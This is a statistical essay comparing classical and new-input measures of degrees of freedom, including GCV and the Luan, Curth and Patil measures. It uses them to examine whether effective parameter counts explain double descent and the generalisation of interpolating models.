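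Nobody appears to have published an estimate of degrees of freedom for a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The largest networks in the most recent study, by Zhou and Landsittel, had 121 weights. One obstacle is computation, since even the least demanding perturbation method requires a second training run as long as the original. The definition is also awkward to apply. A language model learns to predict each word from the words before it, so almost every word is the label for one prediction and part of the input for later ones. To keep the inputs fixed, an analyst would have to change a word where it is a label without changing it where it is an input.

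## Interpolating models and degrees of freedom on new inputs

Even an exact value of df would not help an analyst compare interpolating models, because df is n for all of them. Suppose an analyst fits least squares to 100 training points whose labels are pure noise, using more coefficients than points. Infinitely many solutions fit every label exactly, and the usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum. With 110 independent, normally distributed input variables of equal variance, its error on new inputs averages 12.1σ². With 5,000 such variables, it averages 1.02σ², barely above the σ² that no model can avoid. Both models have 100 degrees of freedom despite this difference in error.

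All interpolating models also have the same fixed-input optimism, 2σ² (twice the noise variance), but fixed-input error can be a very poor guide to new-input error. Patil and colleagues note that some interpolating models approach the lowest possible new-input error as n grows, while their fixed-input error stays at 2σ². A measure that distinguishes good interpolating models from bad ones has to depend on predictions at new inputs.

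### Excess bias and excess variance

Both kinds of test error are the sum of the noise variance, the squared bias of the predictions and their variance. Fixed-input error takes the bias and variance at the training inputs, and new-input error takes them at new inputs. Rosset and Tibshirani use this to split the optimism:

new-input optimism = fixed-input optimism + B⁺ + V⁺.

The excess bias B⁺ is the average squared bias at new inputs minus the average at the training inputs, and the excess variance V⁺ is the same difference for the variance. The fixed-input optimism is an average over possible sets of training inputs.

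For least squares with fewer coefficients than points, neither term is ever negative. If the inputs are normally distributed, the excess variance is exactly

V⁺ = (σ²p/n) × (p + 1)/(n − p − 1),

however the inputs are correlated and whatever the true relationship is. If the linear model is right, B⁺ is zero and the new-input optimism is

σ²[p/n + p/(n − p − 1)].

With 50 variables and 100 points, the optimism on new inputs is 1.52σ², compared with σ² on fixed inputs. For Breiman and Spector's simulation with 40 normal inputs and 60 cases, the same calculation gives a total new-input error, after subtracting the noise, of 60 × 40/19 = 126, close to the 120 they found. Rosset and Tibshirani found that heavy-tailed inputs make V⁺ much larger than the formula gives, as Breiman and Spector's skewed inputs did.

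A linear smoother's prediction at a new input is a weighted sum of the training labels, Σ wᵢyᵢ, so its variance is σ²Σwᵢ². Let W be the average of Σwᵢ² over new inputs. At a training input, an interpolating smoother puts a weight of 1 on that point's own label and 0 on the rest, so the variance there is σ². The excess variance is therefore V⁺ = σ²(W − 1), which is negative whenever predictions vary less, on average, at new inputs than at the training inputs.

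### Generalised cross-validation

Statisticians have had a formula that leads from df to new-input error since the 1970s. If we leave point i out of a least-squares fit, the resulting miss at that point is (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/(1 − Hᵢᵢ), so leave-one-out cross-validation requires no refitting. Generalised cross-validation (GCV), which Peter Craven and Grace Wahba introduced in 1978, replaces every Hᵢᵢ with their average, df/n:

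GCV = training error / (1 − df/n)².

When df is much smaller than n, the GCV score is roughly the training error times 1 + 2df/n, which is Mallows' correction with the training error in place of σ². For flexible models the correction is much larger. At df = n/2, GCV multiplies the training error by four.

Rosset and Tibshirani derive almost the same formula by adding the new-input optimism of a correct linear model to the training error and replacing σ² with its usual estimate, RSS/(n − p). The sum simplifies to RSS(n − 1)/[(n − p)(n − p − 1)], which is close to GCV when n is large. At p = n/2, estimating σ² makes the variance of the error estimate about 16 times what it would be with σ² known.

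The derivation assumes that the linear model is right. If it is wrong, the formula in effect assumes that the squared bias at new inputs is 1/(1 − p/n)² times the squared bias at the training inputs. Rosset and Tibshirani see no reason for this to hold in general. But in their simulations, the estimate was slightly better than leave-one-out cross-validation in almost every setting, including those with a wrong model.

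GCV becomes exact as n and p grow with their ratio fixed. Patil and colleagues cite proofs of this for ridge regression and for least squares with convex penalties, such as the lasso.

For an interpolating model, the formula reads 0/0, but ridge regression gives it a limit. With K = XXᵀ, the ridge residuals are λ(K + λI)⁻¹y, and 1 − df/n is λ tr((K + λI)⁻¹)/n. The factor λ² therefore cancels from the ratio, and as λ goes to zero GCV approaches

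(1/n) Σᵢ (K⁻¹y)ᵢ² / [tr(K⁻¹)/n]².

For pure noise with 100 points and 500 independent normal variables, this averages about 1.25σ², the same as the true new-input error. The rate at which df and the training error approach their limits together therefore gives information about new-input error, but the value df = n does not.

### Luan and colleagues' rescaled optimism

The same model, with n = 100 and p = 500, serves to compare three newer measures. Its weights at a new input x₀ are K⁻¹Xx₀, and averaging their squared length gives

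W = n/(p − n − 1) = 100/399 = 0.251.

Luan, Lee and Zhu (2021), in *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression*, keep Efron's conversion between optimism and degrees of freedom but apply it to new inputs. They take the new-input optimism of a linear smoother, leave out the excess bias, and divide by 2σ²/n. The result is

tr(S) + (n/2)[W − tr(SᵀS)/n],

which they call predictive model degrees of freedom. The first term is the classical df. The second corrects it for the difference in variance between new inputs and training inputs, and vanishes if the "new" inputs are random draws from the training inputs.

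For an interpolating smoother, S is the identity matrix, so the formula reduces to n/2 + nW/2. In the example, this is 50 + 12.5 = 62.5.

Luan and colleagues also calculated it for several ways of drawing a curve through every point with one input variable. The values of W in the table follow from their results.

| Interpolating method | W | Predictive model df, divided by n |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines between neighbouring points | 0.67 | 0.833 |
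| Cubic spline | 0.86 | 0.932 |
| Copy the nearest label | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Spline of degree 11 | 2.24 | 1.618 |

The first row follows from the weights, which are 1 − z and z at a fraction z of the way between two points. The average of (1 − z)² + z² over z from 0 to 1 is 2/3. This method averages two noisy labels, which reduces the noise compared with copying the nearest label. The spline of degree 11 has large positive and negative weights, so noise in the labels makes it swing between the points.

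### Curth and colleagues' length of the weights

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, define an effective number of parameters that depends only on the weights. It is n times the average squared length of the weight vector over any chosen set of inputs. On the training inputs this is tr(SSᵀ), the variance trace that Buja and colleagues discussed in 1989, and it equals n for every interpolating smoother. On new inputs it is nW, which is 25 in the example.

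For k nearest neighbours, the measure is n/k on any set of inputs, so dividing n by the measure gives k. For any smoother whose weights add up to 1, the same ratio can be interpreted as a kind of effective number of neighbours.

Curth and colleagues also apply the measure to regression trees and boosting, by writing each prediction as a weighted sum of labels. A tree's weights depend on the labels, which determine the splits, but the measure treats the weights as fixed. On the training inputs it equals the number of leaves, so each split adds one. The measure therefore omits the search for the best split, which accounted for most of the degrees of freedom in Elder's trees.

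### Patil and colleagues' matched model

Patil and colleagues start from a different reading of the classical definition. A procedure with df = 12 has the same fixed-input optimism as least squares with 12 coefficients. They carry the comparison over to new-input optimism:

1. Take as the reference a least-squares model with d normally distributed inputs, fitted to n points from a correct linear model. Its new-input optimism is σ²[d/n + d/(n − d − 1)].
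2. Find the new-input optimism of the procedure in question.
3. Solve for the d at which the two are equal. It need not be a whole number.

If x is the procedure's new-input optimism divided by σ², then for large n the solution is approximately

d = n[1 + x/2 − √(1 + x²/4)].

When x is small, this is close to nx/2, the classical conversion. As x grows, d approaches n − 1 but never exceeds it, because the reference model's optimism becomes infinite at n − 1. So d cannot take values like the 5,643 degrees of freedom that Janson and colleagues calculated for two data points.

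The measure has two versions. The emergent version uses the optimism on the real labels, so bias at new inputs raises it. For the intrinsic version, the analyst trains and tests the procedure on pure noise with variance σ², which removes the true relationship and leaves only the tendency to fit noise. Because the analyst reruns the whole procedure, this version includes the effect of any search over variables or splits. Both versions apply to any procedure, not only linear smoothers.

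In the example, the training error on pure noise is zero and the error on new inputs is σ²(1 + W), so x = 1.251. The reference model with the same optimism has d = 44.2, since 44.2/100 + 44.2/54.8 ≈ 1.25.

The emergent version depends on the signal. Suppose the true relationship is linear in all 500 variables. The minimum-norm solution can recover only the part of the coefficients that lies in the 100 directions spanned by the training inputs, so on average it misses 400/500 of the signal variance at new inputs. If the signal variance equals the noise variance, x rises by 0.8 and the emergent value is 59. If the signal variance is five times the noise variance, the emergent value is 81.

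### Why the values differ

The table gives all four measures for minimum-norm least squares with 100 points and different numbers of variables. The column for Patil and colleagues shows the intrinsic version.

| Variables p | W | Classical df | Luan and colleagues | Patil and colleagues | Curth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 11.11 | 100 | 605.6 | 90.9 | 1,111.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 100 | 100.5 | 58.2 | 101.0 |
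| 500 | 0.25 | 100 | 62.5 | 44.2 | 25.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 100 | 51.0 | 38.5 | 2.0 |

All three new measures are functions of W, so they rank these models identically. They differ in what they count and in their scale.

Curth and colleagues count only the variance of predictions at new inputs. Luan and colleagues count the gap between training error and new-input error on pure noise, including the part caused by fitting the noise in the training labels. For an interpolating smoother, Luan and colleagues' value is halfway between the classical df and Curth and colleagues' value, for example 62.5 when those are 100 and 25.

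Patil and colleagues measure the same gap as Luan and colleagues but convert it into a number of coefficients differently. Luan and colleagues count one degree of freedom for every 2σ²/n of the gap. At new inputs, however, each further coefficient increases the optimism of least squares by more than the one before. An ordinary least-squares model with 62.5 coefficients would have a new-input optimism of 2.3σ², almost twice that of the interpolating model. The least-squares model whose optimism equals that of the interpolating model has 44 coefficients.

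The choice of scale also matters for ordinary regressions. For least squares with 50 normal inputs, 100 points and a correct linear model, Patil and colleagues' measure is 50 by construction. Luan and colleagues' measure is 76, and Curth and colleagues' is 102, more than the number of data points. Patil and colleagues' matched model is therefore the better choice for a number comparable to a parameter count. Luan and colleagues' value is more convenient for correcting a training error, since multiplying it by 2σ²/n gives the noise part of the optimism.

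### A floor for interpolating models

Patil and colleagues' measure cannot fall below about 0.38n for an interpolating linear smoother, however smooth its predictions are. On pure noise, the training error is zero and the new-input error is σ²(1 + W), so x is at least 1. Setting x = 1 and writing u for d/n, the reference formula for large n becomes

1 = u + u/(1 − u), or u² − 3u + 1 = 0.

The solution below 1 is (3 − √5)/2 = 0.382. With 100 points, the exact lower limit is 37.9 degrees of freedom, and the model with 5,000 variables is already close to it at 38.5. The same limit applies to emergent degrees of freedom and to nonlinear interpolating models, because no model can have an error below σ² on new labels.

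The floor comes entirely from zero training error, as an artificial smoother shows. This smoother returns the training label at each training input and predicts 0 everywhere else. Its prediction at new inputs is constant, which is the least flexible possible, and Curth and colleagues' measure is 0. With 100 training points, however, Luan and colleagues' measure is 50 and Patil and colleagues' is 37.9. Since optimism is a gap between two errors, a measure based on it can't separate a model that is simple everywhere from one that is simple at new inputs but has memorised its training labels.

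### Ridge regression and the lasso

For ridge regression, Patil and colleagues prove that the intrinsic degrees of freedom always fall as the penalty rises and approach zero for very large penalties. They also show that the emergent degrees of freedom are never smaller than the intrinsic ones for linear smoothers that minimise a penalised sum of squares, including ridge regression, minimum-norm least squares and smoothing splines. The excess bias of these smoothers is never negative, so a true signal can increase the optimism but not reduce it.

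When n and p are both large, the exactness of GCV ties the new measure to the old one. The training error is then (1 − df/n)² times the new-input error, and so

x = [1 − (1 − df/n)²] × new-input error/σ².

In the example with 500 variables, adding a ridge penalty of λ = 450 lowers the classical df from 100 to about 50. On pure noise, the new-input error falls from 1.25σ² to 1.05σ². The formula then gives x = 0.75 × 1.05 = 0.79, and the matched model has about 32 coefficients instead of 44.

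The same relation between x and the classical df holds for the lasso under the narrower assumptions of independent normal inputs and a correct linear model. In this setting, the intrinsic version again falls steadily as the penalty rises, and the emergent version is at least as large. Kaufman and Rosset's example of a lasso whose df rises with the penalty is consistent with this, because they built their inputs specially and used the classical df.

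Patil and colleagues also simulated the lasso with 200 points and a signal variance equal to the noise variance. With 30 variables, ten of which had an effect, the intrinsic df matched the number of non-zero coefficients across the range of penalties, as the classical df does. The emergent df was much higher while the lasso kept only a few variables, because omitting relevant variables added bias. It fell to the number of non-zero coefficients once the lasso had selected the ten variables that had an effect.

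With 300 variables, 100 of them real, the intrinsic version fell further below the number of non-zero coefficients as that number grew. The emergent version stayed above the number of non-zero coefficients until the lasso had about 100 of them, then dropped below. At that point, the lasso had found only about half of the real variables.

### Estimation from data

To estimate the emergent version, Patil and colleagues first estimate the error on new inputs, for instance by cross-validation. They then subtract the training error, divide the difference by an estimate of σ², and solve for d. For the intrinsic version, they replace the labels with simulated noise and repeat these steps. An analyst can do this for a neural network without the small label perturbations that estimates of the classical df require.

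The emergent value depends on the noise variance σ², which has to be estimated. Patil and colleagues suggest using the new-input error of the best available model. This estimate is normally too high, because even the best model has some error beyond the noise, so the emergent value is too low. If the best model's error were 1.5σ², the interpolating model with equal signal and noise variance would get a value of 47 instead of 59. The intrinsic value of a linear smoother avoids this problem because it does not depend on σ².

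Mallows and Efron used degrees of freedom to estimate prediction error. Patil and colleagues also reverse this order, using an estimate of prediction error to obtain degrees of freedom. Their measure can describe a model, but it can't help an analyst avoid cross-validation.

Luan and colleagues keep the classical order. Their measure requires the weights and a sample of new inputs, but no new labels. They estimate the error on new inputs by adding the training error, an estimate of the excess bias based on leave-one-out residuals, and 2σ²/n times their degrees of freedom. They tested this on cancer death rates in US counties, with up to 22 variables and 1,000 random splits of the data. The table shows how much higher the selected model's test error was, on average, than that of the best model size.

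| Criterion | 40 training counties | 150 training counties |
|---|---|---|
| Luan and colleagues | 17% | 8% |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 29% | 8% |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 35% | 8% |
| Mallows' Cp | 47% | 11% |
| AIC | 106% | 11% |

The two criteria designed for fixed-input error did worst with 40 counties, when fixed-input error differs greatly from error on new inputs. The differences between the criteria nearly disappeared with 150 counties. The comparison gives the new criterion an advantage, because Luan and colleagues used 598 other counties to estimate σ² and the covariances of the inputs. An analyst with only 40 counties would have to estimate both from those 40.

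### Dependence on the signal

The classical df of a linear smoother is the same for any true relationship, but new-input optimism is not. Luo and Zhu (2025), in *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models*, work out how the signal enters for least squares. For normal inputs and a large sample, the new-input optimism divided by 2σ²/n is approximately

p + (1/σ²) E[m(x)² × xᵀΣ⁻¹x],

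where m(x) is the gap between the true mean and the best linear approximation to it, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The first term is the parameter count. The second is zero if the true relationship is linear, and otherwise gives most weight to misfit at extreme inputs, which have the most leverage on the fit.

For example, suppose the true mean is 0 for negative x and x for positive x, and the model is a straight line through the origin, which has one coefficient. If x is a standard normal variable, the best slope is ½ and the misfit is |x|/2, so the average in the second term is E[x⁴]/4 = 0.75. The total is 8.5 when σ² = 0.1 and 76 when σ² = 0.01, whereas on pure noise it would be 1. A single coefficient can therefore have as much new-input optimism as dozens of coefficients, because the fitted slope depends on which inputs are in the training set.

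Luo and Zhu conclude that a model's complexity should depend on the signal, and they use the whole optimism as their measure. This makes sense for predicting the gap between training and test error, but the straight line in the example can't follow its labels any better when the noise is low. The intrinsic version omits the second term by design, because that term measures a mismatch between model and data.

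They also compared neural networks with kernel regression based on the neural tangent kernel, the linear method that a very wide network approximates during training. The simulations used 1,000 points, one input and a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. The true relationship ranged from a bent line through a flat one to a straight one. The network's optimism was close to that of a correctly specified model, while the kernel regression's was higher, except when there was no signal. The network's optimism relative to σ² grew with the noise, unlike that of the other models.

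The ranking was different on the diabetes data that Zou and colleagues had used. The gap between test and training error grew substantially for the network over 10,000 passes through the data. It levelled off at lower values for kernel regression and ridge regression, and stayed near zero for the linear model. Luo and Zhu take these results as evidence that networks differ fundamentally from tangent-kernel regression.

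The evidence is weaker than that, because the tangent-kernel approximation is unreliable for a network with only 50 hidden units. In the diabetes comparison, ridge regression also had a larger gap than the linear model, although it should have no more optimism than least squares, so the linear model may not have finished training. The experiments do show that new-input optimism can be measured on the same scale for a network and a kernel method, which is not possible with classical df when both interpolate.

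## Whether degrees of freedom explain why large models generalise

Unlike classical degrees of freedom, the versions for new inputs can tell interpolating models apart, and several researchers have used them to explain why large models predict well. The explanation has three steps:

1. A large model that predicts well has few effective parameters at new inputs, however many weights it has.
2. Test error plotted against this effective number, instead of the raw parameter count, follows the U-shaped curve of older textbooks.
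3. Double descent is therefore the product of a badly chosen horizontal axis, and large models generalise for the same reason as small ones: they are not very flexible.

Experiments can test steps 1 and 2. Step 3 is harder to test, because a quantity can correlate closely with test error without explaining it.

### Two ways of adding parameters

The strongest evidence comes from trees, boosting and linear regression. (Boosting builds small trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.) Belkin and colleagues found double descent in all three. Curth and colleagues repeated the experiments with squared error as the loss, using 10,000 training images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In every case, test error peaked exactly where the way of adding parameters changed.

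| Method | Parameters added up to the peak | Parameters added after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | More leaves in a single tree | More full-size trees, averaged |
| Boosting | More rounds, each adding a tree with 10 leaves | More boosted models, averaged |
| Regression on random features | More fitted directions, up to n | More variables, with the number of fitted directions fixed at n |

For trees, the change is unavoidable. A tree cannot have more leaves than training points, and it often stops growing sooner because the labels within each leaf already agree. Once it stops growing, the only way to add parameters is to average several trees into a forest. When Curth and colleagues fixed the number of trees and added leaves, the test error either followed a U-shaped curve or fell and levelled off. When they fixed the number of leaves and added trees, it only fell and levelled off. Double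 descent appears when we plot the second curve as a continuation of the first.

An experimenter can therefore choose where the peak appears. When Curth and colleagues switched from adding leaves to adding trees at smaller tree sizes, the peak moved or disappeared.

In linear regression the change is harder to see, because there seems to be only one way to add parameters. Each new variable in this experiment was a cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the pixel values. With more variables than data points, Curth and colleagues used the minimum-norm solution, and they prove that it is an ordinary least-squares fit with n coefficients:

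1. Factor the table of inputs as X = UDVᵀ, where D is a diagonal matrix with n positive entries and V has n columns, one for each direction in which the training inputs vary.
2. The minimum-norm coefficients are VD⁻¹Uᵀy.
3. Now replace the p variables with the n coordinates Vᵀx. The new table of inputs is UD, which is square, and least squares gives the coefficients D⁻¹Uᵀy.
4. Both methods predict xᵀVD⁻¹Uᵀy at any input x.

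The n directions are essentially the principal components of the inputs, and finding them requires no labels. Once p exceeds n, adding variables improves the directions, but the number of coefficients fitted to the labels stays at n.

Here too, Curth and colleagues could move the peak by fitting fewer than n directions and then adding variables. Alternating between the two ways of adding parameters produced several peaks, some beyond p = n. A second descent also occurred in models that never reached zero training error, so interpolation cannot be its cause.

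### Test error against the effective number

Curth and colleagues define the effective number of parameters at new inputs, m, as n times the average squared length of the weights at those inputs. They measured m for the task of telling the digit 0 from the other nine. In all three methods, m rose up to the peak but not after it.

When they plotted test error against m, the models from the second descent moved back to the left, and the double-descent shape disappeared. In the new plot, varying the number of leaves traces a separate U-shaped curve for each number of trees. Adding trees moves the whole curve left and down and makes its rise less steep. Step 2 predicts the shift to the left. The shift down means that a forest can predict better than a single tree with the same m, so m explains only part of the forest's advantage.

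Curth and colleagues also used m to choose among boosted models that all had zero training error, and the settings chosen this way predicted well. They call this evidence anecdotal. The method is still useful because calculating m requires test inputs but no test labels.

The choice of effective number matters. Wilson makes a similar argument with the curvature count of Maddox and colleagues, Σ h/(h + α), and shows it rising up to the interpolation threshold and then falling, both for the image classifier ResNet-18 and for a linear model. Curth and colleagues object that in linear regression this count does not fall once p exceeds n. They are right if α is fixed. The non-zero eigenvalues of XᵀX are also those of XXᵀ, and each extra variable adds a matrix to XXᵀ that cannot lower any of its eigenvalues, so the count cannot fall. In a linear model, the count can fall only if the penalty or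 the scale of the variables changes with p. This argument does not apply to ResNet-18, whose curvature depends on where training ends.

### Ridgeless regression and random forests

Patil and colleagues did something similar with their matched-model measure. In their least-squares example with 100 points and up to 300 variables, the intrinsic degrees of freedom rose until p = n and then fell. They prove this holds generally when n and p are both large. For the emergent version, they prove the rise and the peak at p = n, but not a steady fall afterwards. When the models are plotted against new-input degrees of freedom, each one with more parameters than points corresponds to some smaller least-squares model, and the best predictor corresponds to a fairly small one.

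Their forest experiment used 2,000 points, 50 variables and a linear relationship with a signal variance four times the noise variance. They grew one tree until its training error was zero, then added more trees. Averaged over 500 simulated data sets, the test error fell, rose and fell again. Once the training error reached zero, the classical df stayed constant, while both new-input versions fell and remained far below n.

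These results support step 1 within a single family of models, but it fails across families. Patil and colleagues compared ridge regression, nearest neighbours and random forests on 200 points with 100 variables, tuning each method for the lowest test error. On data from a linear model, ridge regression predicted best, but with much larger emergent degrees of freedom than nearest neighbours. On data designed to favour forests, the forest predicted best, with much larger emergent degrees of freedom than either rival. When they varied the sample size from 100 to 1,000, ridge regression eventually had both the lowest error and fewer degrees of freedom than nearest neighbours on the linear data. On the other data, the forest never had the lowest error and the fewest degrees of freedom at the same sample size.

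### Neural networks as smoothers

Curth and colleagues left neural networks out, because a network's predictions are not an explicit weighted sum of its training labels. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, found a way to approximate them by one:

1. During a single small training step, the prediction at x changes by about the slopes of the prediction with respect to the weights, multiplied by the changes in the weights.
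2. With squared error, the changes in the weights are a linear combination of the current misses, y − ŷ.
3. If the current predictions are weighted sums of the labels, plus a part that comes from the starting weights, then so are the next ones.

Write wₜ(x) for the row of label weights at x after t steps, and Sₜ for the matrix of these rows at the training inputs. The third step then reads

wₜ(x) = wₜ₋₁(x) + kₜ(x)(I − Sₜ₋₁),

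where kₜ(x) measures how strongly step t links the prediction at x to the miss at each training point. Starting from w₀ = 0 and following the whole run gives the final weights, and m follows from their length.

Jeffares and colleagues checked the approximation on a small network trained to tell 3s from 5s in 1,000 MNIST images. With small step sizes, the error was negligible and orders of magnitude lower than when they approximated the whole run with one linear model around the starting weights. They then reproduced double descent by training networks with one hidden layer, at increasing widths, to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 photographs. The effective numbers of parameters at the training and test inputs diverged where the test error behaved unexpectedly. They found a similar divergence in grokking, where a network memorises its training data early but predicts new cases well only much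 later.

This is the closest anyone has come to extending the argument to neural networks. However, the link kₜ(x) depends on the network's weights at step t, which depend on the labels, and the calculation treats kₜ(x) as fixed. As a result, m omits any sensitivity that comes from the network learning different features when the labels change, just as it omits the search for splits in a tree. Computing the slopes for every training and test example at every step would also take too much computation for very large networks.

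*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) questions how important double descent is. The effect appears when error is plotted against parameter count, and researchers no longer expect to see it under usual practice such as early stopping. If so, changing the horizontal axis to remove the second descent explains an effect that practitioners seldom see, and why a large network trained with early stopping predicts well is a separate question.

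### Circularity

The emergent version of the measure can't explain the gap between training and test error, because it is the same gap converted to another scale. An interpolating model has zero training error, so its emergent value alone determines its test error in units of σ². With 100 points, a value of 59 means a test error of about 2.1σ², whether the model is a spline, a forest or a neural network. A plot of test error against the emergent value must therefore put every interpolating model on the same rising curve, whatever the experiment.

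The usual reply is that the intrinsic version and m do not use the test labels. In *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, Allerbo and Schön (2026) are unconvinced, describing both Curth and colleagues' measure and Patil and colleagues' as "implicitly basically defined in terms of the generalization error". They point out that in linear regression both measures peak at p = n, where the error is known to diverge.

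For a linear smoother we can see exactly how far this objection goes. With the variance written in terms of m,

new-input error = σ² + squared bias + σ²m/n.

When the data are pure noise, the squared bias is zero, so the test error is a straight line in m and step 2 is an identity. When there is a real signal, the bias can vary and the plot contains information, but the quantity on the horizontal axis is still one of the terms on the vertical axis.

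The quantity m is still useful, because an analyst can calculate it from the inputs alone and so predict one term of the error before seeing any test labels. As an explanation, though, it amounts to the statement that noise in the training labels has little effect on the predictions at new inputs. The name "effective parameters" makes this sound like a statement about the size of the model. The blog post *Thinking about statistical modeling, overfitting, and generalization error* points out that regularisation leads to estimates that are less variable, but not necessarily less complex.

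Allerbo and Schön's own measure avoids the circularity. It equals 1 minus the average squared cosine of the angle between the feature vectors of two random inputs. If all inputs have similar features, the model can only make similar predictions for them, and the measure is near 0. For linear regression with p independent normal variables of equal variance, the average squared cosine is 1/p, so the measure is 0.9 for ten variables, 0.99 for a hundred and 0.999 for a thousand. The measure keeps rising past p = n, and double descent still appears when test error is plotted against it. It also depends on the model's features, not on the function that training produces. Allerbo and Schön note that heavy regularisation changes the fitted function but not the features, so their measure cannot explain why a regularised model predicts better than an unregularised one with the same features.

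### Equal effective numbers, unequal errors

The identity above also shows what m leaves out. Suppose an analyst has 100 training points and 1,000 independent normal variables of equal variance, with a noise variance of 1 and a signal variance of 5. The analyst fits the first p variables by least squares, taking the minimum-norm solution when p exceeds 100. The signal is either spread evenly over all 1,000 variables or confined to the first ten.

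| Variables used | m | New-input error, signal spread evenly | New-input error, signal in the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.2 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 61 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

The smallest and largest models have almost the same m. When the signal is spread evenly, the largest model predicts better, because the smallest model's ten variables can capture only 1% of the signal and the other 990 act as extra noise in the labels. When the signal lies in the first ten variables, the smallest model is five times as accurate. The weights of a linear smoother depend only on the inputs, so no measure calculated from them could distinguish the last two columns.

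A model with few effective degrees of freedom can therefore predict well or badly. A full explanation of why a large model predicts well must also account for its small bias, which depends on how well the model suits the problem.

### Why training finds such a solution

With 1,000 variables and 100 points, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the labels exactly. The minimum-norm set has m = 11. Another set, which uses only the first 110 variables and has zeros for the other 890 coefficients, has m = 1,111. Both belong to the same model class and have zero training error, so the low effective number comes from the solution that the procedure picked. The measure does not explain why the procedure picked that solution.

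In linear regression, gradient descent that starts from zero adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the coefficients at every step, so it can only reach the one interpolating solution that has this form, which is the one with the smallest norm. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, note that proofs of this kind cover linear models and certain special networks, whereas the function a deep network learns depends intricately on the architecture, the data and the details of training. Wilson credits soft inductive biases, such as weight decay, which favour simple solutions without forbidding complicated ones. His explanation still needs to account for where such a preference comes from in a network trained without any explicit penalty.

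*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) supports this point with the random-label experiments. Networks can fit random labels, which they could not do if training in effect chose from a simple class of functions. The paper concludes that the learning algorithm has no simple model class and generalises well anyway.

This is a strong objection to accounts based on capacity, but a weaker one to m. Minimum-norm regression with 1,000 variables can fit any labels, including random ones, and still have m = 11, because a model can fit every label at the training inputs and have small weights everywhere else. For neural networks, the random-label experiments can't settle the matter, because no classifier could do better than guessing on new cases. The squared error of a network's outputs would show how much the memorised noise affected its predictions at new inputs.

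### Benign overfitting and effective rank

The main alternative to counting effective parameters is benign overfitting, which means fitting the noise exactly at almost no cost to prediction. Peter Bartlett and colleagues gave conditions for it in minimum-norm linear regression in 2020. The conditions concern the variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the inputs along their principal directions. Set aside the k leading directions, where k is the smallest number for which the remaining variances add up to at least a constant multiple of n times the largest of them. The effective rank of the remaining directions is

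R = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²,

with both sums over j > k. It equals the number of remaining directions if they all have the same variance, and it is smaller if a few dominate. The part of the new-input error that comes from noise is then, up to constant factors,

σ²(k/n + n/R).

Since the same part of the error is σ²m/n, this means m ≈ k + n²/R. With 5,000 variables of equal variance and 100 points, k is zero and R is 5,000, so the formula gives m of about 2, which matches the actual value.

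Suppose instead that there are 100 training points, ten directions with a variance of 100 each and 10,000 with a variance of 0.01 each. The formula gives 10 + 1 = 11. Together the weak directions have a variance of 100, and in the fit they act like a ridge penalty of about 100, which shrinks the coefficients of the strong directions by about 1%. The weak directions exactly fit whatever part of each training label the strong ones miss. They contribute almost nothing at a new input, because its weak coordinates are nearly unrelated to those of any training point. If the signal lies entirely in the strong directions, the error at a new input is about 1.1σ².

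So benign overfitting is more an explanation of when m is small than an alternative to effective parameters. A signal in the weak directions would also cause bias, because the penalty leaves only about 1% of those coefficients and the signal would be almost entirely lost. Patil and colleagues connect their measure to a classification of overfitting as benign, tempered or catastrophic, according to whether the error above σ² vanishes, stays bounded or grows without limit as the sample grows. For the noise part of the error, these cases correspond to an m that grows more slowly than n, in proportion to n, or faster than n.

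Curth and colleagues also consider benign overfitting entirely compatible with their argument, since m varies greatly among interpolating models. Benign overfitting remains a theory of linear regression with given variables, whereas a neural network learns its features from the labels. *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024), an online notebook that praises Curth and colleagues' work, fairly reflects the mood among statisticians. Its author sees no contradiction between interpolation and learning theory, but is not "altogether easy about how to fit the parts together".

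### Comparisons of generalisation measures

Another test of an explanation is whether its measure predicts which networks generalise. In a 2020 study, Yiding Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with systematically varied settings and compared over 40 measures, mostly norms, margins and forms of sharpness (how steeply the loss rises around the solution). Some popular measures failed badly. In the same year, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues argued that an average correlation can hide such failures, and that a measure should be judged by the setting where it predicts worst. No measure they tested was reliable by that standard. New-input degrees of freedom seem to be missing from comparisons on this scale, although the intrinsic version would take only one extra training run per network, on pure noise.

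Newer proposals often replace the parameter count with a measure that falls as networks grow. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) introduces a "Riemannian dimension", which fell steadily as networks became wider or deeper and was about a thousand times smaller than the VC dimension. Test performance improved at the same time, as the effective-parameter argument predicts, but many other quantities also change steadily with size.

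*Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives how test error depends on the norm of the weights in ridge regression on random features. In the simplest case, the input variables are independent with variance 1, and the average squared prediction at a new input equals the squared norm of the coefficients. For least squares or minimum-norm regression on pure noise, that average is σ²m/n, so the squared norm is proportional to m. Plotting error against the norm then removes double descent for the same reason as plotting it against m.

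Fewer dimensions are not always better, however. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, examined 52 pretrained image classifiers and calculated the effective dimension of each network's final representation, using the same formula as R but with the variances of the network's activations. Networks with a higher effective dimension were more accurate. After adjusting for the number of parameters, the correlation was 0.75 on CIFAR-10 images and 0.67 on ImageNet, the photographs on which the networks had been trained. This is compatible with a low m, because a network can have a rich representation and still make predictions that barely react to noise in single labels. A claim that good networks are low-dimensional therefore needs to specify which dimension it means.

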